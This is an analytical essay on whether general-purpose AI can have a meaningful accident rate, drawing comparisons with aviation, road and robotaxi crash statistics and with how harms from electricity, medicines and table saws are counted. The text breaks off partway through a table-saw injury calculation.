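# Whether general-purpose AI can have an accident rate

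## What an accident rate is and why transport can have one

An accident rate is the number of defined harmful events divided by the amount of a defined activity in which those events could have happened. That amount of activity is called exposure. Aviation bodies and road agencies have long used accident rates to compare years, countries and operators, and to judge whether a change made travel safer. As AI systems take on work in which a mistake can hurt someone, people ask for the same kind of figure. The request is reasonable for an AI that does one job. It is harder to know what the figure would mean for general-purpose AI, which is a model or system that people can use for many different tasks its maker did not fix in advance, such as an assistant built on a large language model. Such an AI may be able to have an overall accident rate, or only narrower rates for a single task, a field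 such as medicine, or one company's use of a model.

Commercial aviation has two well-known accident rates for 2025. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million flights (IATA, 2026). The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, counted 85 accidents in about 38 million flights, or 2.2 per million departures. Both leave out light aircraft, with a cutoff at 5,700 kg. The flight counts are nearly equal, so the gap must come from which events each body counts as accidents. IATA counts an event only if it involves a death, the loss of the aircraft, or major damage that costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured reserve value, whichever is lower. Either rate can be used to track aviation accidents over time, as long as nobody compares one body's figure for 2024 with the other's for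 2025.

Deaths are the usual numerator for accident rates on American roads. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates that there were 36,640 in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). Americans drove about 3.32 trillion miles that year, which gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. A death counts if it occurs within 30 days of a crash involving a motor vehicle on a public road. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA estimates a rate of 0.99 (*Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026), though first-quarter rates tend to be lower than the annual figure.

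Dividing by exposure can reverse the impression that a raw count gives. In the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic reduced driving, American traffic deaths fell by 0.3% from the year before, but the rate rose from 1.09 to 1.43 deaths per 100 million miles. In Los Angeles, by contrast, crashes involving Waymo's robotaxis tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell, as Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*.

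### What makes the transport rates work

To calculate an accident rate, someone has to be able to count the activity. A flight has a beginning and an end, and two organisations that count flights separately get almost the same total. Counts of miles driven are slightly less exact because the Federal Highway Administration estimates them from traffic data, but a mile has a fixed definition.

The rate also needs a stated boundary on what it counts. IATA excludes executive jets, military missions and test flights. Risk still varies widely within that boundary. In 2025 the rate was 0.16 accidents per million flights for airlines registered in North Asia and 7.86 for those registered in Africa. It was 1.03 for jets and 4.08 for turboprops. The world average is therefore a poor guide to the risk of any particular flight, but a reader can find out exactly which flights it includes.

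Finally, the systems have to change slowly enough for rates from different periods to be comparable. Fatal air accidents are so rare that IATA pools them over five years. The rate was one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. These rates can be compared because aircraft, airports and crew procedures improved between the two periods but stayed largely the same. The rule for what counts as an accident also has to stay the same, and even in aviation it doesn't fully do so. The $1 million damage threshold has not risen with inflation since 2005, so milder accidents now qualify, and IATA has had to recalculate some past rates after revising its criteria.

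### Per demand, or per mile and hour

A flight is a single event, whereas a mile is an amount of continuous travel. Safety engineers make the same distinction between a rate per demand and a rate per unit of time or distance. A reactor's emergency shutdown system is idle nearly all the time, so the relevant measure is its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails the next time it is needed. For a pump that runs all day, the measure is a failure rate per hour.

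Risk accumulates in similar ways under the two kinds of rate. If a system fails with probability *p* on each demand, and the demands are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* demands is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If events arrive at a steady rate λ per mile, the chance of at least one in *d* miles is 1 − e^(−λ*d*). When these chances are small, they are roughly *np* and λ*d*.

Converting between failures per demand and failures per hour requires knowing how often demands occur. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands fails about once in 2,000 hours if it receives five demands an hour, and about once in 20 hours if it receives 500. The hourly rate is higher in the second case only because the system is used more often.

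Aviation usually measures accidents per flight because the most common accidents happen mostly during or near take-off, landing and taxiing. In 2025, the most common were tail strikes, landing gear events, runway excursions and ground damage. A twelve-hour flight has one take-off and one landing, the same as a one-hour flight. A car can hit something at any point on its journey, so distance is a better measure for cars.

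Some activities can have an accident rate per trip or per mile. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, and it now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If the empty share grows, crashes per ride will rise even if crashes per mile stay the same.

### Driverless cars have a crash rate

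Being AI is no bar to having a rate. By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes the crash rates for those miles beside a human benchmark:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
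| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The serious-injury figure is based on about three crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Too few miles have been driven so far to test deaths separately.

Most of the work is in building the benchmark for human drivers. The company takes police-reported crashes from the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. In the any-injury row, it also adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report. It makes no such adjustment in the other rows, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

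Both columns count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Nationally, human drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the smaller number would make the fleet look about three-quarters more dangerous, relative to human drivers, than it is.

A company's assessment of its own cars should be checked independently. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published such a check in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records for automated vehicles from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, incidents that weren't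 real crashes (such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car), and two with incomplete descriptions. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's own figure, from a different period and method, was 82%. That agreement is good evidence, although Teoh and colleagues call their coding of the descriptions subjective, and the mileage still came from Waymo.

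The same records contain 50 police-reportable crashes of vehicles from Cruise, a former rival, and 10 from Zoox. Neither company published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and no federal rule requires companies to do so. Mileage from another source is a poor substitute. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles by dividing incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven in California alone. It also counts near misses and software faults as incidents. The paper calls this rate comparable to the crash rate of human drivers, but says the comparison requires caution for these reasons.

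Even the best of these figures don't measure how often the software makes an error, because they count crashes regardless of who was at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the more serious recent crashes and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

The total number of crashes depends on how much people drive as well as on the accident rate. The journalist David Zipper argued in Streetsblog NYC (2026) that robotaxis could be safer per mile and still bring more crashes if they lead people to travel more by car. Waymo replies that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% for that to happen, which it considers unrealistic. The effect depends largely on what each ride replaces. Based on Waymo's injury rates, its cars could drive five miles for every human-driven mile they displaced without increasing injury crashes.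 But a ride that replaces a bus trip displaces hardly any human driving, so its miles mostly add risk.

Like aviation, robotaxis have activity that is easy to count, because each car logs every mile, and a domain that is bounded by design. Engineers call this the operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, under which a system is designed to work. Waymo's cars are "Level 4" on the scale set by the standards body SAE International, which means that they drive without human supervision, but only within such conditions. No car has reached Level 5, which would require it to drive itself anywhere.

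An accident rate applies only to the domain in which it was measured. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in cities with no appreciable snowfall, so it is no evidence about a motorway in a blizzard. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument that the domain is part of the claim, and that extending the claim beyond it requires new evidence.

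The robotaxi falls short on slow change. Waymo pools the miles driven by successive software and hardware releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. It points out that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' emergency braking systems in the same way. Pooling is defensible for judging the programme's overall effect on road safety, but it gives much weaker support to a claim about the latest release, for which Waymo relies on separate testing before launch.

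### Model, system and deployment

An accident rate also has to be the rate of something, and with AI that could be the model, the system or a deployment. The model is the trained network that turns inputs into outputs. The system is the model plus everything built around it, which in a robotaxi includes the sensors, maps and brakes. A deployment is one particular use of the system, with its own instructions, tools, users and human checks. The ride service in Phoenix is one example, with its streets, its passengers and the remote staff who can guide a car in unclear situations.

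An accident rate depends on where a system is deployed. Waymo treats its technology as a single driver, but its any-injury rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies even more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. An overall rate for "the Waymo model" would be an average over whichever cities the company served that year.

For a robotaxi, the distinction adds only a little precision, because every deployment is still a car carrying people through a city. A language model can be used in thousands of deployments that have almost nothing in common. On an ordinary day, a model that its maker offers as a chat assistant and also rents to other businesses might reword a cover letter and tell a parent how much paracetamol a small child can have. It might summarise contracts for a solicitor who checks every line, and grant refunds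 at an online shop where nobody checks them. A programmer might leave it alone for six hours to rewrite a payment system, a job in which it issues several hundred commands, while somebody else uses it to write a fantasy novel.

It is hard to say what counts as a "flight" for general-purpose AI. One could count messages, conversations, tasks or hours, and each would give a different total for the same day. Counting tasks gives the cover letter the same weight as the payment system, while counting hours gives the novel as much weight as the payment system and the question about the child's dose almost none. Lin and colleagues note that a model with more users, or more varied ones, may accumulate more failures without being less reliable.

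General-purpose AI also has no equivalent of a robotaxi's city limits, unless somebody sets one for a particular use. The maker may replace the model within months, and a shop that uses it can rewrite the assistant's refund instructions overnight. The numerator, the number of accidents, is also uncertain. A robotaxi's sensors register a collision when it happens, but the company that runs an assistant may never find out that a dose it gave was wrong.

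## Deciding whether one overall rate is worth having

A single accident rate for a general-purpose model would cover all its deployments. Critics mainly object that the model's uses share no activity that anyone could count, that its domain has no clear boundary, that the model and the software around it keep changing, and that nobody has specified what the model is for, so it is unclear what would count as a failure.

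An objection of this kind might show that no such rate exists. It might show only that nobody can measure the rate, or that the rate would not help anyone make a decision. These claims are easy to confuse, and a good reply to one can fail to answer the others.

### No common activity

Safety engineers traditionally assess a product in the place where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and gives the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. An hour in the care home and an hour in the factory carry different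 risks to different people, so there is little reason to add them together. There is even less reason to add together the uses of a general-purpose AI, which can include writing a cover letter and answering a question about a child's dose of paracetamol.

Dividing any count of events by any amount of exposure gives a number. A country's death rate combines heart disease, drowning and house fires, in a population that includes infants and ninety-year-olds. The people counted don't need to share an activity, because the exposure is being alive for a year. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be harms per thousand users per year. This rate exists whatever the users are doing, but it is harder to measure than a death rate, because many countries register almost every death and no register of AI harms is nearly as complete.

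The objection does more damage when somebody tries to use the number. An overall rate is an average of the rates for the separate tasks, weighted by how much of the use each task makes up:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Suppose one in 10,000 medical questions to an assistant leads to harm, as does one in 10 million of all other requests. If medical questions make up 1% of use, the overall rate is about 1.1 harms per million requests. If they grow to 3% of use, the rate rises to about 3.1 per million, even though the assistant has not become more dangerous at any task. A clinic that relied on the rate of 1.1 per million would underestimate its own risk by a factor of about 90. To correct for this, the clinic would need the operational profile, a list of tasks and each one's share of use.

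National death rates have the same weakness, since they rise as a population ages, but they are still useful. When deaths jump well above their usual level, officials know that something is wrong before anyone knows the cause. An overall rate for an AI service could give the same kind of warning, as long as the mix of uses changes slowly.

### No boundary to the domain

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can properly evaluate the risk of a general model without an operational design domain, meaning a statement of the conditions in which it will be used. A risk assessment lists hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and then estimates how likely and how severe each one is. The hazards depend on where and how people use the system. A general model comes with no stated conditions of use, so the list has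 no natural end, and Khlaaf calls the evaluation "intractable" because there are so many possible applications.

The paper compares this with type certification in aviation, where a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and has no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model, and considers it unproductive to insist on first evaluating the model for every conceivable task. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) apply the same argument to military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that a model's scores on puzzles and generic tasks don't support claims about how it would perform in command and control or intelligence gathering.

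Engineers run into a smaller version of this problem with ordinary components. The car safety standard ISO 26262 lets them analyse a part separately from any particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues say they have found this difficult, and describe a flat electric motor that one of them advised on. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Although the motor had only a handful of possible uses, analysing every arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual design.

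These are good reasons to doubt anyone who claims to know a general model's risk before release, but a measured accident rate covers only past use. Whatever people did with a model in October is a finite set of tasks, even if nobody could have listed them in September. Similarly, aviation regulators don't certify a generic aircraft, but IATA publishes one accident rate that covers jets and turboprops of many designs.

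IATA's total is meaningful partly because it counts only flights under an air operator's certificate, so a regulator has already approved every airline in it for commercial flying. Nobody screens the uses that would go into an overall rate for a language model. In November people may start relying on the model for something that hardly anyone tried in October, and October's rate would contain almost no evidence about it. The rate would still be usable as a record of what happened, but it would be a poor basis for approving new uses.

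### No specified function

Khlaaf uses a standard engineering definition under which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits. A reactor's shutdown system has a required function, and everyone involved can tell whether it worked. A chat assistant's required function is much less clear. McDermid and colleagues note that engineers can look for deviations in conventional systems because those systems have a "tight scope", and that applying the idea to general-purpose AI needs more research. Even for a single task, there may be no agreed right answer. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that evaluators often have to compare an AI with the people or software it replaces, which were never formally certified either.

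All of this makes it hard to calculate a failure rate for a general model. An accident rate measures harm instead. IATA includes a wrecked aircraft whether or not any part of it failed. Khlaaf also separates failure from harm, because in safety engineering a system can do what its designers intended and still hurt someone. People can therefore count the harms from a model even if it has no specification. They will sometimes need to judge what the model should have done, for instance when a parent misreads an ambiguous answer about a dose, but they can do that case by case.

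A commenter on the online essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* makes a similar point about a metal rod in a car. If the rod meets a safety standard, the car is exactly as safe as it would be with the same rod in a world without that standard. The commenter adds that using the rod without the standard would still be unwise, because being safe and being a sensible choice are different things. Without the standard, the mechanic has one less reason to trust the rod.

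An overall AI rate can likewise exist without a specification, but nobody would know what level to require. Engineers do have target levels for well-defined safety functions. The strictest in a table by Khlaaf and Myers West allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. Nobody has set a comparable target for an assistant that answers medical questions and also writes fantasy novels.

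Khlaaf also makes an argument that applies to all software. Hardware parts fail at random as they wear out or are damaged, so engineers can measure an average time between failures. Software failures are systematic because they come from design flaws, and only a design change removes them. Khlaaf concludes that treating software failures as random is technically infeasible and would not uncover the flaws.

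A systematic flaw can produce a stable rate of failure because the circumstances that trigger it occur with some frequency, although the rate cannot show engineers where the flaw is. A program that mishandles 29 February fails every time it runs on that date and never on any other. It fails about once in 1,461 runs if a company runs it daily, but never if the company runs it only on the first of the month. The rate depends on both the program and how it is used, which is a reason to measure rates for each deployment.

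Developers of conventional safety software mostly don't rely on failure counts. Instead, they design and check software more rigorously as the consequences of failure get worse. Khlaaf doubts this will be enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. If that is right, evidence from actual use matters more for AI than for ordinary software, even when the evidence is incomplete.

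### No stable system

Before aircraft and nuclear plants enter service, their makers often have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues explain that a traditional safety case is largely settled once engineers have validated the design, and remains so until the design changes. AI developers, by contrast, discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. The model's behaviour varies with the wording of a request, and further training or new software that connects it to tools can change its risks. A business that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes, and so may be unable to keep using the version it tested.

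A changing system can have an accident rate for a given period, just as a country has a death rate for a year in which people were born, died and moved away. The difficulty is collecting enough evidence before the system changes. A popular service may be used enough to provide it. At 100 million conversations a day, a harm with a one-in-a-million chance per conversation would occur about 100 times a day. If the maker could detect those harms, it would have a reasonably precise rate within a week.

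An AI model's maker usually can't detect harms before the model changes. Bad legal advice may do damage months later, in a dispute the maker never hears about, and by then the model may have changed. The problem is worse for a small company that uses an assistant a few hundred times a day, because it may see no serious harm during the life of one version. So changes between versions mainly make the accident rate hard to measure, and this is a much bigger problem for rare or slow harms than for frequent, visible ones.

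### What belongs to the model

A rate for a whole model also assumes that safety is a property of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, it isn't. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful page or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The model that writes it has no access to the harmful page or attachment, so it can't distinguish the request from a legitimate one. They conclude that questions about safety are meaningful only in a specified context.

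The essay is mainly about misuse, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies "less strongly" to other failures, including accidents. They also set aside people's overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, where they accept that studying the models makes sense. They cite an investigation in which most models had high rates of incorrect answers to questions about an election. Their essay is therefore weaker evidence against an accident rate for a model than its title suggests. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue more firmly that safety emerges from the whole system and is never a property of one component.

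In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Someone could accept this claim about where to fix problems and still doubt that a model has an accident rate. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that work on aligning models is not useless. But if changing a model can prevent harm in many deployments, at least part of the cause must lie in the model.

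Some faults do occur wherever a model is used. Safety engineers use the term "common mode failure" when several systems fail in the same way, for example because they share a design. McDermid and colleagues expect such failures to matter for general-purpose AI. Two products built on one model may share its limitations, and even two different models are likely to have similar limitations if they learned from the same data. The danger is greatest when one copy of a model checks another's work, since both may miss the same mistake.

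The same fault in a model can cause accidents at different rates in different places. Suppose a model gets one dose in 1,000 wrong. In a hospital where a pharmacist catches 99% of the mistakes, patients get a wrong dose one time in 100,000. In an app with no check, they get one one time in 1,000. If a new model makes half as many mistakes, and the pharmacist still catches the same share, the rate of wrong doses halves in both places. Each model's error rate on this task therefore helps anyone choosing between the two. To work out an accident rate, they would also need to know what checks are in place and how often a wrong dose does harm.

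McDermid and colleagues contrast downstream safety with "upstream" safety, the work AI developers do on a model's general abilities and safeguards. In some upstream tests, attackers got past a model's safeguards in tens of percent of attempts. Downstream engineers may require no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours. McDermid and colleagues say that whether this gap is acceptable depends on the context of use, which upstream frameworks mostly lack.

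They suggest that upstream work should supply known types of failure, which downstream engineers can then trace through a particular application. For example, a model may perform worse when conditions differ from those in its training, so engineers of a self-driving car would ask whether the differences between German and French road signs could send the car onto an unsafe path. This approach uses what all deployments have in common without requiring an overall accident rate.

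### One event, many rates

Philosophers have known about the reference class problem since the nineteenth century. Any event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and there is often no principled way to choose among them. The lack of a single correct accident rate for AI is an example of this problem, though critics sometimes treat it as peculiar to AI. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency.

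Flights have the problem too. Consider a turboprop flight in 2025 by an airline registered in Africa. IATA's figures put it in at least four classes:

| Class of flight | Accidents per million flights, 2025 |
|---|---|
| All flights | 1.32 |
| Turboprops | 4.08 |
| Airlines registered in Africa | 7.86 |
| Turboprops of airlines registered in Africa | 14.96 |

All four rates are correct, and the highest is 11 times the lowest. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't always work. A jet flight by an African airline that belongs to IATA falls into two classes, African jets (a rate of 3.59) and IATA members (0.72). Neither class contains the other, and IATA's summary gives no rate for flights in both.

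Narrow classes also contain few events. For turboprops registered in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, the rate was zero in 2024 and 64.86 accidents per million flights in 2025. The 2025 rate comes from four accidents in about 62,000 flights. In the extreme case of a class with a single flight, the accident frequency would be either zero or one.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) shows that the problem shrinks when people make predictions about many cases at once. Suppose two models predict each patient's risk of returning to hospital, and they disagree substantially about a large share of patients. An analyst can collect the patients for whom the first model predicts a much higher risk than the second, and check how many actually returned. The result cannot match both predictions, so at least one model is wrong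 about that group and the analyst can correct it. Repeating the process removes most of the disagreement, but it does not settle the right probability for any single patient. A similar method could reconcile conflicting estimates of harm from an AI assistant, but only if somebody recorded the outcomes of many individual uses.

The decision at hand usually determines which class to use. A hospital considering an AI to check doses needs the rate for dose checks in hospitals with similar staff and procedures.

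An overall rate is useful to people who bear the total harm, whatever task caused it. An insurer that covers all of an AI company's liabilities is one example, because its payments depend on total claims. A government might also want to know whether harm from a widely used model is growing faster than its use. Both would also need the total number of harms and would want to know when the mix of uses had shifted.

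People deciding whether a model is safe enough to release or buy may be the most likely to ask for one overall accident rate. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the idea of safety as a property of models has persisted because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true: companies could decide on a release with confidence, and responsibility for harm would be clearer. An overall rate is appealing for the same reasons, but it could lead a buyer to choose the worse model. If doctors use one model for difficult cases while people use its rival mostly to polish emails, the doctors' model may have the higher overall rate even if it is safer at every task both models perform.

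## How harm from electricity, medicines and power tools is counted

Like general-purpose AI, electricity, medicines and power tools have many uses. Electricity runs hospital ventilators and Christmas lights, doctors prescribe the same medicine for several conditions, and a table saw can trim a floorboard or cut the parts of a chair. Governments have counted the harm from all three for decades. They publish many rates for each technology, and each rate divides the harm by something people can count or at least estimate, such as people, workers, months of treatment or saws.

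### Electricity

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission counts people electrocuted by household products outside work. Its *Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* (2023) estimates 110 such deaths in 2018, 100 in 2019 and 90 in 2020. Standardized to a fixed mix of ages, the death rate was 0.347 per million people in 2018 and 0.305 in 2019.

Population works as the measure of exposure because nearly everyone lives with electricity. But the rate is little help in judging the risk of any one use, because the same 0.3 deaths per million covers both hairdryers and pumps in flooded cellars.

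Rates by occupation are more specific. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) tries to record every death at work, and according to ESFI, an American electrical safety organisation, it confirms each one from at least two independent sources. ESFI uses these records to report 6.01 electrical deaths per 100,000 workers among people who install power lines and 2.89 among electricians. BLS's *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations* gives 3.3 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers from all causes across the whole American workforce in 2024, so the electrical death rate for line installers is nearly twice the average worker's rate for all fatal work injuries. It is also about 200 times the rate at which household products electrocute the general public, so an average of those two rates would misstate the risk to both groups.

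Electricity also kills people by starting fires. In 1990, CPSC's *Consumers Can Prevent Home Electrical Fires* put the annual toll at 160,000 home electrical fires and some 900 deaths, compared with about 300 electrocutions in and around the home. Counting only electrocutions would have missed three-quarters of the combined deaths. The figures are too old to show today's risk, but they show how much an accident rate can depend on which harms are counted.

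The rate also depends on which deaths are included. An older CPSC table lists 230 electrocutions by consumer products in 1995, or 0.9 per million people, about three times the 2019 rate. Household electricity probably became safer, but CPSC also changed how it decides which deaths to include. For 2002 and 2003, the new method gave rates about two-thirds lower than the old one.

People who compare coal, nuclear and wind power often use another rate, deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity generated. The deaths include those of miners killed at work, people killed by air pollution from power stations, and victims of dam failures and reactor accidents. All of these deaths come from producing electricity, so the amount produced is a sensible measure of exposure, and the rate helps a government decide what kind of power station to build. A householder can't use it to judge whether a toaster is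 safe. Energy used would also be a poor measure of exposure for electrocutions, because a water heater uses far more energy than a drill, but the drill's cord is more likely to be cut or get wet. The equivalent rate for AI would be deaths from data-centre pollution divided by the amount of computing supplied, which would not measure harm from the advice an assistant gives.

### Medicines

Rates of harm from medicines usually refer to a named drug. In Europe, for example, a side effect listed as "common" in a drug's leaflet affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the people who take the drug. Hospitals often count harms from medication, called adverse drug events, per admission. For drugs that people take for years, researchers prefer a rate per patient-year, in which one patient treated for two years counts the same as two patients treated for one year each.

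The same harm can look larger or smaller depending on how exposure is measured. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale and colleagues, 2016) followed 46,021 adults at primary care clinics in Quebec who started 151,305 prescribed drugs between 2005 and 2009, and found 3,484 adverse drug events. That is 7.6 events per 100 patients, or 2.3 per 100 prescriptions. The paper reports 13.2 per 10,000 person-months, which is about 1.6 per 100 person-years. According to MDedge, the study counted an event only when a drug was stopped because of an adverse effect, so it left out side effects that patients put up with.

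A monthly rate is an average over the whole treatment period, and here the risk was higher in the early months. Pharmacy Times' *Off-Label Drug Use Makes Adverse Events More Likely* reports that around 70% of the events happened in the first year, and half of those in the first three months. That is about 1,200 events, or 35% of the total. Even if all 151,305 treatments had lasted three months, the rate for those months would be about 27 per 10,000, twice the overall rate. Some treatments must have been shorter, so the true early rate would be higher still. A study that followed the same patients for longer would probably report a lower monthly rate, even though the drugs would be no safer.

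The overall rate also hides large differences between drugs and between patients. MDedge gives 66.2 events per 10,000 person-months for drugs against infections, 18.1 for drugs that act on the central nervous system, and 8.4 for a group that includes the asthma drug albuterol. Treatment length may explain part of the gap, because a course of antibiotics often lasts only days and its side effects fall within that time. Patients taking eight or more drugs had over five times the risk of those taking one or two, according to McGill University's *BEWARE*.

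A regulator approves a medicine for stated conditions, but doctors may prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use. Eguale and colleagues mainly studied the effects of this practice. Of the prescriptions they studied in Quebec, 11.8% were off-label, and Healio (2015) reports that 80.9% of those lacked strong scientific evidence.

| How the drug was used | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted risk relative to approved use |
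|---|---|---|
| For an approved purpose | 12.5 | 1.00 |
| Off-label, all | 19.7 | 1.44 |
| Off-label, with strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 |
| Off-label, without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 |

The off-label rate was 58% higher than the rate for approved uses before adjustment, and 44% higher after adjusting for other differences, such as the type of drug and the number of drugs a patient took. There was no clear increase in risk where strong evidence supported the off-label use, though the range of uncertainty ran from 12% lower to 38% higher.

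The study can't prove that off-label prescribing caused the extra harm. Doctors may prescribe off-label when approved treatments have failed, so some of these patients may have been harder to treat. But the pattern suggests that whether a use is on the drug's label matters less than whether there is good evidence for it. General-purpose AI has no list of approved uses, but only some of its uses have been tested. The drug results are a reason to report harm from tested and untested uses separately.

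That is possible only if somebody records what each use was for. The Quebec clinics had an electronic record system in which doctors could enter the reason for a prescription and its outcome. Without that information, Eguale and colleagues would have known the overall rate of 13.2 but not whether off-label use was riskier. They recommend designing future health records to include the same information.

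Drug regulators also collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. These are called spontaneous reports, because nobody is following a fixed group of patients. They help regulators notice unexpected problems, but they can't show how often those problems happen. Nobody knows what share of events people report, news coverage can sharply increase reporting, and the drug may not have caused the event. The number of people who took the drug is also missing from the reports. For example, 200 reports could mean a risk of 1 in 50,000 if they cover every case among 10 million users, or 1 in 5 if they cover 1% of the cases among 100,000 users. Collections of AI incidents taken from news stories have the same gaps.

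Medicines also harm people who were never meant to take them. In 2024, American emergency departments treated an estimated 48,099 children under five for drug poisoning, according to CPSC, or 261 per 100,000 children that age. A rate per prescription would make little sense here, because many of these children had presumably taken somebody else's pills.

### Estimating injuries from a sample of hospitals

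Nobody has to notify the government after cutting a finger on a saw, so CPSC estimates such injuries with the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), the same source as the poisoning figure. According to CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions*, the system uses a random sample of about 100 of the more than 5,000 American hospitals with emergency departments.

Each case gets a weight, roughly the number of similar cases it represents nationwide. If a hospital represents 60 hospitals of its size, each of its patients counts as about 60 people. Adding up the weights gives the national estimate. In 2024, the sampled hospitals recorded 1,457 injuries from home workshop saws, and their weights add up to 84,030. Allowing for sampling error, the likely range is about 71,000 to 97,000. Dividing the estimate by the population gives 25 injuries per 100,000 people.

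Only 77 of the 100 hospitals reported that year. CPSC compensates by increasing the weights of those that do report. When a hospital leaves the system, CPSC first asks the nearest hospital of the same type and size to replace it (CPSC, 2025).

The system counts only people who go to an emergency department. For 2015, CPSC estimated that table saw blades caused 30,800 injuries treated in emergency departments and 54,800 treated in any setting, including doctors' offices. The larger figure comes from a model that applies known ratios between emergency and other cases, which vary with the patient's age and sex and the type of injury. CPSC's *Death and Injury Report 2024* uses the same model for consumer products in general.

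Changes in where people seek treatment can look like changes in safety. Emergency visits for product injuries fell by 18% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Minor injuries such as sprains fell by over 40%, while amputations stayed fairly stable, according to the National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries*. People played less sport that year, but some of those with sprains probably stayed at home instead of going to hospital.

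CPSC is now replacing the system. CPSC (2026) says the old system drew on roughly 70 hospitals and included none in 14 states, which made rare or fast-growing hazards hard to detect. The new version should cover all 50 states and be fully in use by the start of 2027. If estimates jump that year, analysts will need to work out how much of the change comes from the new sample.

A rate per head can also mislead about how dangerous a product is to use, because it doesn't account for how many people use the product or how often. In 2024, the rate of injuries involving stairs, ramps, landings and floors was 921 per 100,000 people, about 37 times the rate for workshop saws. But almost everyone uses floors and stairs throughout the day, while most people never use a workshop saw. The saw injury rate was 47.9 per 100,000 for men and 2.5 for women, most likely because far more men use these saws.

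### Injuries per table saw

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it. To find out how risky the saws are, CPSC divides injuries by the number of saws in use. CPSC (2023) gives an estimated 30,000 emergency-treated blade injuries in 2021 and 10.039 million saws:

30,000 ÷ 10,039,000 = 0.00299, or 29.9 injuries per 10,000 saws

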